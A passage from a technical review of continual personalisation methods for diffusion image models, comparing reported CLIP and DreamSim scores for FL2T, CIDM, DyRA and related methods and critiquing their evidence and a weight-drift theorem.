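| Mix-of-Show, merged adapters | 75.86 | 75.75 | 65.26 | 70.62 |
| random neurons, with the penalty | 73.15 | 73.30 | 65.05 | 72.92 |
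| selected neurons, no penalty | 73.06 | 74.65 | 66.89 | 77.02 |
| Concept Neuron Selection | 74.88 | 76.95 | 67.21 | 79.22 |

Both the selection and the penalty help, but even changing randomly chosen neurons gives better results than C-LoRA on three of the four scores. Much of the advantage may therefore come from changing so few weights. Liao and colleagues also had to write their own version of C-LoRA for the comparison. They generated 50 pictures per prompt and picked the best as representative, so the scores may not show how often a method fails.

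### Forget Less by Learning Together: letting concepts inform one another

The earlier methods mostly try to keep concepts from interfering. Kaushik, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Less by Learning Together through Concept Consolidation*, suggest that related concepts can also help each other. Their method, FL2T, first trains each concept independently. In a second round, a small transformer compares the embeddings learned for all the concepts with the current prompt and produces a relevance weight $\lambda_i$ for each of the other concepts. These weights scale CIDM's penalty on overlapping adapters.

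As printed, the formula fits poorly with the aim of sharing knowledge. A larger weight makes the penalty stronger, so the formula pushes a concept furthest from those that the transformer scores as most relevant.

FL2T doesn't depend on the order of the concepts, because all of them finish the first round before the second begins. The second round needs the other concepts' embeddings but not their photographs. This is a looser form of continual personalisation, and a user who later added an eleventh concept would presumably have to repeat the second round.

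Kaushik and colleagues tested three sets of ten concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, again using CLIP scores.

| Concepts | CIDM: likeness | FL2T: likeness | CIDM: prompt | FL2T: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDM's own test set | 78.0 | 79.8 | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| celebrities | 73.3 | 76.1 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| ImageNet objects and animals | 81.2 | 83.7 | 78.5 | 79.0 |

On the first set, one dog's score rose from 73.7 to 85.3, which accounts for more than half of the total gain in likeness. The CIDM scores for that set are also the ones Dong and colleagues published, so the comparison probably combines two teams' experiments. The other two sets are better evidence, since likeness improved for all twenty of their concepts. FL2T also still scored higher than CIDM when the ImageNet test grew to 30 concepts.

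These scores come from the end of training. Without scores from just after the model learned each concept, they can't show whether FL2T forgets less or learns better in the first place.

### The argument about weight drift

Kaushik and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why FL2T should forget less. Let $m_i$ be the gradient of the loss for concept $i$. They describe CIDM's training step as the plain sum of these gradients and FL2T's as a weighted sum:

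$$M_{\text{CIDM}}=\sum_i m_i\qquad M_{\text{FL2T}}=\sum_i\lambda_i m_i\qquad -1\le\lambda_i\le 1$$

If $M_{\text{CIDM}}$ is not zero, some choice of weights makes $M_{\text{FL2T}}$ shorter than $M_{\text{CIDM}}$. At least one gradient must point partly in the direction of the sum, so reducing its weight slightly shortens the sum.

The proof is correct but shows very little. Setting every $\lambda_i$ to 0.5 also halves the step, as does halving the learning rate, and setting them all to zero stops learning. The theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist, not that the transformer finds them. Other weights in the permitted range can make the step longer. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0.1) add up to (0, 0.1), which has length 0.1. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the sum is (0.5, 0.05), which is about five times as long.

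The argument also relies on short steps being harmless. A small change to a weight that an old concept depends on can do more damage than a large change elsewhere, and many small steps can add up. The theorem doesn't describe the actual methods either. CIDM trains on one task at a time instead of summing gradients from all of them, and FL2T applies $\lambda_i$ to the overlap penalty, not to each concept's gradient. The evidence for FL2T therefore comes from its test scores.

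### Freezing half of each adapter

More recent work tries to prevent interference by fixing one of an adapter's two matrices before training. In *Crafting Your Evolving Dreams*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) criticise CIDM's overlap penalty for depending heavily on its settings. Their method gives one matrix random values, because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, and freezes it in every other layer. It trains only the most important entries of the other matrix.

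*Continual Concept Personalization in Diffusion Models via Residual-Space Adaptation* (Liu, Simsar and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen matrices on a much longer sequence of 101 concepts, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its own method, adapted from DyRA, chooses the frozen matrix deliberately rather than at random. Before each new concept, it records the inputs that reach each layer, removes the directions that earlier concepts have used, and assigns the strongest remaining directions to the new adapter.

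DreamSim, a network designed to match human judgements of similarity, measures likeness. Forgetting is the average drop in likeness between the moment the model learns a concept and the end of the sequence. Adding this drop to the final score gives the likeness just after learning.

| Method | Just after learning | At the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| both matrices trained | 0.676 | 0.639 | 0.037 |
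| one matrix random and frozen | 0.641 | 0.644 | −0.003 |
| orthogonal adaptation | 0.641 | 0.644 | −0.002 |
| DyRA | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.000 |

Freezing a random matrix was enough to eliminate forgetting, but the model learned each concept less well. Ordinary adapters learned the concepts best but then lost that advantage. DyRA had the highest final score, although all four final scores lie within about 0.01 of each other. The losses were also much smaller than with the ten celebrities, perhaps because the 101 concepts cover 17 classes and are less alike than ten faces.

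DyRA can also run out of unused directions. With a setting that reserves more of them per concept, the key and value matrices in cross-attention had none left after about 77 concepts. Text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 have 768 dimensions, so each concept had used about ten directions. The last 20 concepts averaged 0.634, compared with 0.645 for the whole sequence. The setting in the table left some directions free, but a long enough sequence would presumably use those up too.

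### Knowledge outside the learned concepts

None of these experiments measures open-world forgetting. Liao and colleagues state that Concept Neuron Selection preserves the base model's general abilities, but they support this with prompt scores for pictures of learned concepts. Dong and colleagues also score only pictures of learned concepts, as do Kaushik and colleagues. The main test by Liu and colleagues uses the trigger alone as the prompt.

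Laria and colleagues found open-world forgetting after fine-tuning on a single concept. It is unknown whether this forgetting builds up over ten or a hundred concepts, since later changes could add to earlier ones or partly cancel them. Repeating their classification and colour tests after each new concept would answer the question. Until then, a forgetting score of zero means only that the learned subjects still look the same, and the model's images of ordinary cows and streets may have changed.
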